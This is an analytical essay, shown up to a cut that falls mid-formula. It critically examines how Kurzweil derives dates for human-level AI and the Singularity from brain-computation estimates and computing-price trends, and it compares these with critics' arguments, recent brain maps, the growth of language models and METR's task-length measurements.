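Korotayev's equation can at least be compared with events after the list ends. It implies four major shifts between 1829 and 2000 and nearly five more between 2000 and the start of 2026, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev does not expect the curve to continue this way. He thinks 2029 is roughly when the pace of change stops rising and begins a long decline. He therefore gets almost the same date as Kurzweil from the same milestones but draws the opposite conclusion.

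## How an estimate of the brain's computing power gives the date

Getting a date from a price-performance curve requires deciding how much computing power is enough. Kurzweil uses the human brain as his standard. His estimates of its capacity range from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second, depending on the year of the estimate and on how closely he expects a computer to imitate the brain.

### Counting connections

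In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied three rough figures:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps.

Kurzweil assumed that the brain does most of its computing at the connections between neurons, and that a connection performs one calculation each time it acts. He called the figures "conservatively high".

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil again multiplied neurons by connections and assumed that each connection acts 200 times a second, or once every five milliseconds. This time he interpreted the result, about 10^16 per second, as the number of "synaptic transactions". Models of single neurons suggested that a computer needs about 1,000 calculations to imitate one transaction, so a simulation at this level of detail would take 10^19 cps. He thought that only "uploading", which means copying a particular person's memories and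 personality into a computer, might require so much. For a machine that matches human abilities in general, he kept the figure of 10^16 cps but justified it differently.

### Scaling up from the retina

The new grounds came largely from Moravec, the roboticist who charted a century of computing before Kurzweil did. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

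10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had also started from the retina and got 10^13.

This approach estimates how much computing a program needs to do the brain's job, regardless of how the neurons do it. Kurzweil defends it by pointing to the artificial pancreas, which regulates insulin without simulating each cell of a real one. The argument is fair for organs whose output engineers can specify, but nobody can yet do that as exactly for most of the brain.

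Moravec looked for support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could effectively apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too, and would have given 3 × 10^13 or 3 × 10^15 instructions per second for the brain.

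Kurzweil added two more estimates. Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 cps, and the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. A University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, took 10^8 cps. Kurzweil argued that the three results corroborate one another because they agree to within a factor of ten. The table also shows what each estimate would give if scaled up by the number of neurons.

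| Region | Computation (cps) | Neurons | cps per neuron | Whole brain, scaled by neurons | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10 | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| Hearing | 10^11 | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The close agreement depends on scaling the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. Scaling all three by neurons makes the estimates differ a thousandfold. Treating the retina differently is arguably justified, because many of its cells only sense light, and leaving those cells out would raise its estimate somewhat. But the cerebellum is also unusual. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book by a programmer who specialised in efficient code, points out that the cerebellum holds three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. Its neurons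 are about 27 times as dense as those in the rest of the brain, so scaling by volume changes an estimate based on it a good deal.

The regions are not a random sample either, because researchers can imitate a region only once they know what it does. Those on the list all handle sensing and movement. Imitating the regions that handle planning or language could take much more computation per neuron, or much less.

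Kurzweil's three estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, but he raised the figure to 10^16 because the study of the brain was at an early stage.

By 2024 he had removed the margin. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts the brain at 10^14 cps, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. In a Science Friday radio interview about the book, Kurzweil gave the latest price-performance as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. The change therefore affects how the forecast is judged, since this is just above the new threshold but about 75 times below the old one.

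Lowering a threshold after the data have fallen short of it is a form of data selection, whatever the motive. Kurzweil could answer that 10^14 was already within his range in 2005, and that he had openly described the hundredfold margin above it as caution. But a reader who accepted the 2023 date because of that margin should not count the forecast as met without it.

### From thresholds to dates

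The date also depends on the budget, usually $1,000. Moravec gave an economic reason for this figure. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Human-like machines would make sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. His argument assumes that each machine replaces one person. With a budget of $10 million, Kurzweil's fitted formula reaches 10^16 cps in 2010 instead of 2023.

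The formula gives the dates in the second column of the table. The other columns start from the formula's value for 2000, about 2.5 billion cps per $1,000, and assume that price-performance doubles at a constant rate after that. *Will our children become cyborgs?* derives the 18.4-month doubling time by fitting a straight line to the chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book.

| Threshold for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 18.4 months | Doubling every two years |
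|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 cps (one brain, 2024 figure) | 2017 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10^16 cps (one brain, 2005 figure) | 2023 | 2034 | 2044 |
| 10^19 cps (one brain, neuron by neuron) | 2031 | 2049 | 2064 |
| 10^26 cps (ten billion brains at 10^16) | 2049 | 2085 | 2110 |

Kurzweil gave the dates 2023 and 2049 in 2001 and kept them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

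In the main text of the book, Kurzweil reads a different date for the computing power of one brain, 2025, off his chart and then looks for ways to bring it forward. Chips designed for a single task could improve price-performance a thousandfold, which he counts as a gain of eight years. Borrowing idle computers over the internet could add another factor of 100 to 1,000. At face value, the two together would bring the date to 2010 or earlier, but he settled on "around 2020". He therefore used a fair amount of judgement to set this date, on which the rest of his timetable for 2029 depends.

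A less rigorous estimate, of the brain's memory, gives a similar date. Kurzweil supposed that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as positions in chess, and that these make up perhaps 1 percent of everything the person knows. He assigned each chunk a million bits, based on his experience designing systems that store such knowledge. The total is 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2018. Moravec counted one byte for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons and got about 80 times as much. When Kurzweil based his own estimate on connections, he got 10^18 bits, 100,000 times his estimate from chunks.

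### Why errors seem not to matter

Kurzweil answers doubts about the threshold by arguing that even a large error would change the date little. If the estimate of the brain's computing power were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote in 2005, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. The delay would be about 15 years for a factor of a million and about 21 years for a factor of a billion.

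The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If price-performance doubles every T years, raising the threshold by a factor k delays the date by

delay = T × log₂(k).

A thousandfold error is only about ten doublings, so even a very bad estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date by a limited number of years. This is a strength of forecasting from exponential growth. Critics who say only that the brain is more complicated than Kurzweil thinks, without saying how much more, have not shown that his dates are far off.

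But the delay also depends on T, which Kurzweil assumes keeps shrinking. With his formula, raising the threshold from 10^16 to 10^19 moves the date from 2023 to 2031, close to the eight years he claimed. If computing power instead doubles steadily every two years, a thousandfold error delays the date by 20 years, a millionfold error by 40 and a billionfold error by 60. At 18.4 months per doubling, the delays are 15, 31 and 46 years.

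The double exponential therefore produces the dates and also makes them look insensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If growth is merely exponential, as the roughly straight line on Kurzweil's 2024 chart suggests, neither the dates nor that apparent insensitivity holds. On that line, the gap between his lowest and highest estimates of the brain's computing power corresponds to about 25 years of growth, more than the interval between 2023 and 2045.

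The estimate could also err in Kurzweil's favour by being too high. If 10^12 cps is enough, as scaling up from the retina by neuron count suggests, then sufficient hardware has been cheap for years and something other than hardware has been missing.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by comparing the computing hardware that the world makes in a year with the capacity of all human brains, rather than $1,000 of hardware with one brain. He puts the capacity of all human brains at 10^26 cps (10^16 cps per brain × 10^10 brains). He wrote that people spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion (10^12 dollars) by 2030, which is a billion times $1,000.

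In the early 2030s, on his figures, each lot buys 10^17 cps, so a year's production comes to

10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps,

equal to all human brains. By the mid-2040s each lot buys 10^26 cps, and production comes to

10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps,

which is a billion times as much. He rejects the first date because equality is not yet a "profound expansion of our intelligence", and accepts the second because a billionfold increase is.

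The formula does not quite support this. For 2045 it gives 10^24.4 cps per $1,000, about a fortieth of the figure used in the argument. At that level, a year's production of computers would have 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, and the multiple would reach a billion only in late 2048. For the early 2030s the formula gives a higher figure than the text does. Its value for 2030 is 10^18.4, about 25 times the text's figure.

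The book's two figures imply that price-performance doubles about every six months between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, a pace the formula does not reach until the 2070s. The inconsistency would shrink if the later figure includes gains from specialised chips and the earlier one does not. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 cps per $1,000, which includes both specialised chips and borrowed computers. He uses it to estimate production at up to 10^29 cps a year. But borrowing computers can't add to the world's total, which already includes every machine running at full speed.

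Spending is also uncertain. The appendix's figure for 2005, a trillion dollars a year, is ten times the one in the main text. Under the formula, however, a tenfold difference shifts a date near 2045 by only about two years.

The choice of a billion as the multiple affects the date more than any of these errors. With spending fixed at $1 trillion, the formula gives a year's production of computing power equal to that of all human brains in 2026. Production reaches a thousand times that level in 2034, a million times in 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. Someone who judged a different multiple to be profound could date the Singularity to any of the other years.

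Kurzweil has not always used the same multiple. Elsewhere in the same chapter he describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", and in the introduction to the 2024 book he writes of "millions of times" the computing power that biology gave us. He may not intend these phrases as exact thresholds. But the multiple changed by a factor of about a million while the date stayed at 2045, so the date can't depend on it very strictly.

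AI Impacts suggested that a billion could be an upper bound, the point by which something disruptive should already have happened. That reading is the most defensible, though it changes "around 2045" to "by about 2045". AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's production with all existing brains, when he should compare the total stock of machines. Under the formula, production in 2045 grows about 2.7-fold each year, so all the computers ever made would have only about 1.6 times the capacity of the latest year's output. Counting them makes the date only about six months earlier.

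### What counts as a calculation

All these figures assume that a brain and a computer can be measured in the same unit. *Will our children become cyborgs?* objects that the unit is inconsistent even among computers. On a mainframe of the 1960s or 1970s, an instruction to move a number might take one machine cycle and an instruction to add two numbers might take six, yet each counted as one instruction. Later ratings count floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. Converting one rating into the other requires assumptions about the mix of operations the computer performs.

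The difficulty is greater for brains. Kurzweil notes that a single transistor, used as an analog device, can multiply two values, while digital circuits need thousands of transistors to do the same. An engineer could count the transistor's work as one operation or as all the steps of the digital circuit that would replace it. The work of a connection between neurons can be counted in the same two ways. Kurzweil used the first in 2001, when he counted it as one calculation, and the second in 2005, when he counted it as a thousand.

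Kurzweil himself gives a more extreme example. The atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state so often that one could credit the rock with about 10^42 calculations per second, though it does no useful work. A brain weighs about as much, so the same method would give it about 10^42 as well. To avoid this, Kurzweil adopts an "equivalence principle", under which one counts only the calculations in the simpler of two methods that give the same result.

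The principle is sensible, but it makes the threshold depend on software. It equates the brain's capacity with the computing power that the most efficient program with human abilities would need, so a better algorithm would lower the threshold. Nobody can measure that power before someone has written such a program. Until then, anyone making an estimate like Moravec's is assuming that the unwritten parts will be about as efficient as the written ones.

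*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing power needed to copy a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. It gives about 10^18 floating-point operations per second for a model of neurons that send each other pulses, 10^22 if the model must include the electrical behaviour within each cell, and 10^25 if it must include the cell's chemistry. Kurzweil's upper bound of 10^19 holds only if the model can leave out the finer detail. Computing power would take 18 years to grow from 10^18 to 10^25 on his formula, and 36 years if it doubled every 18.4 months.

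*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) estimates, as Kurzweil does, the computing power needed to match the brain at tasks. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent. His central figure lies between the figures Kurzweil gave in 2005 and 2024, so it doesn't suggest that Kurzweil chose an unusual threshold. But the range is so wide that it is hard to derive a date from it, since moving from 10^15 to 10^21 adds 17 years on Kurzweil's formula and about 31 at the steadier pace.

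### Insect, mouse and human

Kurzweil's best-known computing chart marks the computing capacities of an insect, a mouse, a human and all humans as levels that the curve crosses in turn. The labels make an abstract quantity easy to picture, but they can also lead readers to mistake a level of computing power for a level of ability. In Washington Monthly in 2005, Drum took the chart's argument to mean that a $1,000 computer could already emulate an insect's brain.

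The AI researcher Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, took that claim literally and tested it. The chart shows $1,000 buying the computing capacity of an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and return to the hive. A computer with the same abilities could fly a military drone for miles, choose a target, drop a grenade and return. Yet in November 2024, he wrote, people in Ukraine still flew such drones by remote control, though both sides had strong reasons to automate them. He concluded that Kurzweil's timeline was at least 23 years too early and that human-like intelligence should not be expected before the late 2040s.

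Kurzweil can easily reply that his labels refer to hardware, which he says is not sufficient. If computers have had enough power for a bee since 2001, then the missing part is the program. But if a machine can reach the insect line and, more than twenty years later, still not do what insects do, we can't use the date a machine reaches the human line to predict when one will do what humans do.

It is also uncertain where the insect line belongs. Moravec credited each neuron with 1,000 instructions per second, or 10^8 for a housefly with 100,000 neurons. The computer in Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle that could follow roads on long trips, had the same power. The formula reaches this level for $1,000 in 1994. If each of the fly's neurons instead has a thousand connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, as Kurzweil assumed for humans in 2001, the fly needs 2 × 10^10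 cps and the date becomes 2003.

Piekniewski's own forecast keeps a faulty assumption from the chart he criticises. By adding a fixed delay to the human date, he assumes that machines will acquire the abilities of insects, rodents and people in that order. By 2024, however, AI systems could write essays and pass bar exams, as Kurzweil points out in the introduction to his latest book, while on Piekniewski's account no machine could yet do a bee's job.

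## Whether enough computing power yields intelligence

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program. Kurzweil conceded this in the 2001 essay and thought the software mattered even more than the hardware. A chart of computer prices can't show whether the decade or so he allowed for the software is realistic, so he needed another trend to support that estimate.

### The plan to copy the brain

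Kurzweil found that trend in brain scanning. He argued that because the brain already runs the software of intelligence, engineers could study how it works and program computers to use the same methods. In 2001 he considered this reverse engineering the most promising of several routes. In *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), his reply to Lanier, he estimated that the speed, bandwidth and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year.

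Kurzweil expected researchers to be able to map all the neurons and connections in a human brain during the 2020s. They would start with dead brains, which they can freeze and scan one thin slice at a time. By about 2030, billions of nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record its details from close by.

Kurzweil thought an intelligent machine would only need to imitate what each region of the brain does. Copying a particular person would take more detail. His main example was Watts's software model of hearing, which covered more than a dozen regions. It helped a speech recogniser pick out one speaker against background sounds, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions by about 2031.

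He also cited attempts to copy neurons. Researchers in San Diego wired artificial neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like an all-biological one. Other groups had moved from copying single neurons to clusters of tens, hundreds and then thousands. If the clusters had doubled in size every year from 1,000 neurons in 2001, they would reach 100 billion, roughly the size of a human brain, in about 2028. But a cluster can produce the right kind of electrical activity without doing anything useful, and its size doesn't show how much of the brain's software anyone understands.

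### Whether understanding keeps up with data

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), the neuroscientist David Linden argued that data about the brain can grow exponentially while understanding of it does not. He wrote that Kurzweil's timetable needs a miracle in the 2020s to turn the accumulated maps and recordings into an explanation of how the brain works. Linden doubted Kurzweil's dates, but not that the predicted advances were possible.

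He also asked, in a passage that Big Think quotes, how a nanobot could move through the brain without leaving a trail of destruction. The nanobots in Kurzweil's 2001 essay travel through the capillaries, which would avoid most damage. But they would have to read the chemistry of each connection through the capillary wall. Kurzweil thought that existing sensors could scan in enough detail at close range, and that engineers only had to make them smaller and cheaper.

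Lincoln Cannon replied that Linden's miracle might be unnecessary. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (Cannon, 2011), he agreed that understanding of the brain grows only linearly but pointed out that engineers might copy a brain without understanding it. Similarly, a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read.

The difficulty is knowing which details of a brain to copy. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has used it to simulate the worm's full range of behaviour. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Copying a brain therefore requires understanding its parts, even if not the whole.

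Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, made this point with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They thought anatomy alone would not explain how a brain works, any more than it explains how a bird flies. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would have the software by 2045, whether by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch.

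Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. The more closely researchers study neurons, for example, the more variation they find. Allen and Greaves added that breakthroughs in neuroscience come irregularly and so shouldn't be expected to follow a smooth curve like Moore's law.

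Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that the two had cited only his 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in his book. His main answer to the complexity brake was that the brain repeats the same structures many times, so its design must be far simpler than it looks.

Chip design does have a complexity brake. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort, but the doublings continued because companies hired the researchers. To show that the brake rules out success by 2045, Allen and Greaves needed to estimate its strength and how much effort people will put into overcoming it. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts set out Allen and Greaves's argument step by step and judged that they had given too little evidence to settle the question. Slow progress with far to go does not by itself mean that researchers will miss a particular date.

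### A million lines of code

Kurzweil also uses genetics to argue that the brain's design is simple enough to recover. In 2010 he gave the following calculation:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four forms and so holds two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by his rounding.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, so it can shrink to about 50 million bytes without losing information.
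3. About half of that, 25 million bytes, concerns the brain.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

The second step is uncertain. In 2001, Kurzweil put the brain's share at about 100 million bytes in one essay and 23 million in another.

A finished brain contains much more information than this. Kurzweil estimates that a record of all its connections and their chemistry would fill thousands of trillions of bytes. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", which is roughly the ratio between the two figures. His explanation for the difference is that the genome sets up processes that begin with partly random wiring, which organises itself as the person learns.

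The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). He argued that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and rules for when cells should make them, but not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which he thought Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists had to find out by experiment that RHEB helps to control how cells multiply, because its effect depends on other proteins and nobody could work it out from those bytes.

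The figure of 12 bytes is a little unfair. Three base pairs specify each amino acid, so RHEB needs 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes, and most of the repetition that Kurzweil removes lies outside protein-coding sequences. But 138 bytes would not show what the protein does either.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and had used the genome only to show that an equivalent system would not need trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) accepted the repetition but denied that the copies are interchangeable. Myers argued that each neuron has its own shape and connections, and that these differences matter even though the genome doesn't specify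 them. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that all the software it runs must be equally simple.

The comparison doesn't quite work. A processor's software comes from outside, but so does what a person learns, and Kurzweil allows for learning. The genome does limit how much inherited information goes into a brain, but a short set of instructions is useful only with something that can carry it out. To grow a brain from 25 million bytes, a computer would also have to simulate the chemistry by which cells turn DNA into living tissue, and Kurzweil's total doesn't include that. The length of a program is also a poor guide to how long it will take to discover.

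Myers gave protein folding as an example of how far biology had to go. Nobody could yet reliably predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, a step he called essential, and he forecast that by 2020 nobody would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. The forecast held, because a protein's shape is only part of what determines its functions. But in late 2020, ten years after Myers wrote, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could.

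Kurzweil's own forecast is harder to check. As Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted, he promised only that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain's "basic functions", which would let him claim success at almost any point.

### Software that gets slower

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published by Edge, Lanier argued that software doesn't improve the way hardware does. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His new laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but indexing took all night.

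Part of the reason is that in many tasks, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the size, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle a problem only about 32 times as large in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, the faster computer can handle only about ten more items. Lanier also complained that software is brittle, since a small error can crash a large program, and that programmers have to keep new code compatible with old. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

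Kurzweil replied with an example from his own business. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. In 2001, one cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and made far fewer mistakes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors.

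That estimate creates a problem for his forecast. Between 2001 and 2029, a quantity that doubles every year grows about 270 million-fold, but one that doubles every six years grows only about 25-fold. If programmers had to write human intelligence by hand, the date would depend mostly on their productivity, and cheap hardware would help little. Kurzweil instead planned to take methods from the brain and combine them with programs that learn, such as neural networks, which he thought could become complex without becoming brittle.

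Algorithms, the methods a program uses, can also improve much faster than programmers' productivity. In 2010 the US president's science advisers reported an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, which Kurzweil used in his answer to Allen. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, some 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms doubled in speed roughly once a year. But this is a single favourable case, and Lanier's laptop is a single unfavourable one, so neither shows how fast software improves in general.

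### The step from trend to success

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected in *Kurzweil's Argument for the Success of AI* (2006) that a step is missing between Kurzweil's trends and the success of AI. Kurzweil can at least compare the hardware curve with a threshold, however uncertain, but he has no threshold for software. Nobody knows how detailed brain scans must be, or how many regions of the brain researchers must model, before the result is intelligent. Myers similarly complained in 2010 that Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it.

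The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew on his experience with unsolved problems in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post that shares its title with Linden's later article. Theorists can often state a problem precisely and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how far away the solution is. Aaronson therefore preferred to work on easier questions that someone would have to answer first. If pressed for a guess, he would have predicted "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" before human-level AI, though he allowed for surprises.

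Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge that AI was far off. He agreed that nobody can use Moore's law to date a research breakthrough, but argued that this makes the date unpredictable, not necessarily late. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible to most people when it was a hundred years away, and still did when it was five years away. His argument counts equally against Kurzweil's precise date for the software and Aaronson's estimate of centuries.

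### How much of a brain researchers have mapped

By 2025, the largest finished maps of whole brains were of fruit flies. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), mapped 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections in a female's brain. A map of about 166,000 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025.

Researchers have mapped the connections in only small pieces of mammalian brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what neurons do with how they connect. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a similar volume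 of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. That is roughly a millionth of a human brain, whereas Kurzweil expected complete maps this decade.

A forecast based on these numbers depends almost entirely on the starting point. From the worm in 1986 to the adult fly in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map grew about 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would arrive around 2107. In March 2023, Michael Winding and colleagues published a map of a fly larva's brain, with 3,016 neurons. Starting from there, the number doubled every three and a half months, a rate that would produce the human map in 2030. Doubling once a year, as Kurzweil assumed for scanning, gives 2044. The 2030 date is the least trustworthy, because work on the adult fly had begun years before the larval map came out.

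Some of these maps have already led to working simulations. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain from its wiring and an estimate of which connections excite and which inhibit. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total passed a threshold. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly start feeding. This supports Cannon's view that a copy can work before anyone has a theory of the whole. But the model does not learn, and its tests covered only feeding and grooming.

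Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to estimate properties of neurons and connections that a wiring map does not show. They built a simulated network using the mapped wiring of part of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion while keeping that wiring fixed. The simulated neurons then responded much as real ones do.

### Networks that nobody copied from a brain

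Developers built the AI systems that now hold conversations, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, first to predict the next word. They did not derive these systems from brain scans. Neuroscience did contribute the artificial neuron, which dates from the 1940s, and the networks that first recognised images well were based partly on studies of the visual cortex from around 1960. But these ideas are decades older than the mass of scanning data on which Kurzweil based his plan.

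The success of these networks is evidence against the critics' timelines. Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since reproduced a wide range of human abilities without that understanding, and they still can't explain in detail how their own networks reach an answer. Allen and Greaves could reply that they were writing about machines that match people in everything, and that their deadline is 2045. Aaronson's guess of centuries looks much too long, although he allowed for surprises.

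Lanier had mocked colleagues who thought a neural network might simply grow, with the help of Moore's law, until it had a moment of insight. Networks did become far more capable as they grew, but growth alone was not enough. Most language models rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that fairly counts as one of the unforeseen intellectual achievements Lanier said would be necessary.

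Kurzweil's favoured route did no better than the critics' timing. But in the 2001 essay he described a second route, in which engineers would train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read and understand on their own by the 2010s. He deserves credit for the second route, which is a good description of how language models came about. Its accuracy lends less support to his date, because he justified his software timetable mainly by the progress of brain scanning and had no estimate of how fast trained networks would improve.

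Language models also bear on his dispute with Myers. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT consists mainly of about 600 lines of code and can reproduce a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model. The model learns almost everything it can do from its training text. Kurzweil was therefore right that a small design can lead to complicated abilities. But the 600 lines do nothing without large software libraries, powerful chips and billions of words of text, just as a genome does nothing without a cell.

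### Cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms

Networks improved partly because computing became cheaper, but developers also spent more on it, and better algorithms let them get the same result from less computing. The price trend Kurzweil charted therefore accounts for only part of the networks' success, which came by a different route from the one he preferred. Researchers have estimated how fast each of these factors changed.

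The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of training had grown about 2.4-fold a year. If computing grew fourfold a year, each dollar must have bought about 1.67 times as much computing as the year before. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

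| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.4-fold | 36 percent |
| More computing per dollar | 1.67-fold | 21 percent |
| Better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 43 percent |

On these figures, the price trend that Kurzweil charts accounts for only about a fifth of the progress. The shares are rough, because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the share of algorithms could be anywhere from 55 down to 30 percent. With a different method, they credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to the growth in computing, but that growth came from bigger budgets as well as cheaper chips.

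The contributions of computing power and algorithms may not be separable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Small-scale experiments and published results accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. The transformer would therefore have made much less difference with 2012 budgets, and much of the later spending would have achieved less without it.

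Kurzweil's chart tracks how much computing $1,000 buys, so it leaves out the effect of bigger budgets. At the 18.4-month doubling time of his 2024 chart, a company with $100 million worth of computers is about 25 years ahead of someone who spends $1,000. But budgets can't keep growing 2.4-fold a year, because a training run that costs $100 million today would then cost more than $600 billion in ten years. Once spending grows more slowly, progress will have to come mainly from cheaper computing and better algorithms. The algorithms may also improve more slowly if their gains depend on ever larger amounts of computing.

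## Extrapolating measured AI performance instead of computing prices

A forecaster who doubts that computing power translates into intelligence can instead measure how well AI systems perform and extrapolate that trend. This avoids the need to estimate the brain's capacity in calculations per second and to argue that a computer with that capacity would be intelligent, as Kurzweil does. The performance trend also reflects bigger budgets and better algorithms.

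The drawback is that ability has no obvious unit. The best-known chart of this kind measures tasks by how long they take people, a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had noticed that AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, failed more often at stringing the steps together than at any single step. Task length should therefore predict whether an agent succeeds, and in METR's data it did.

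### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks the results, describes the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

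p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

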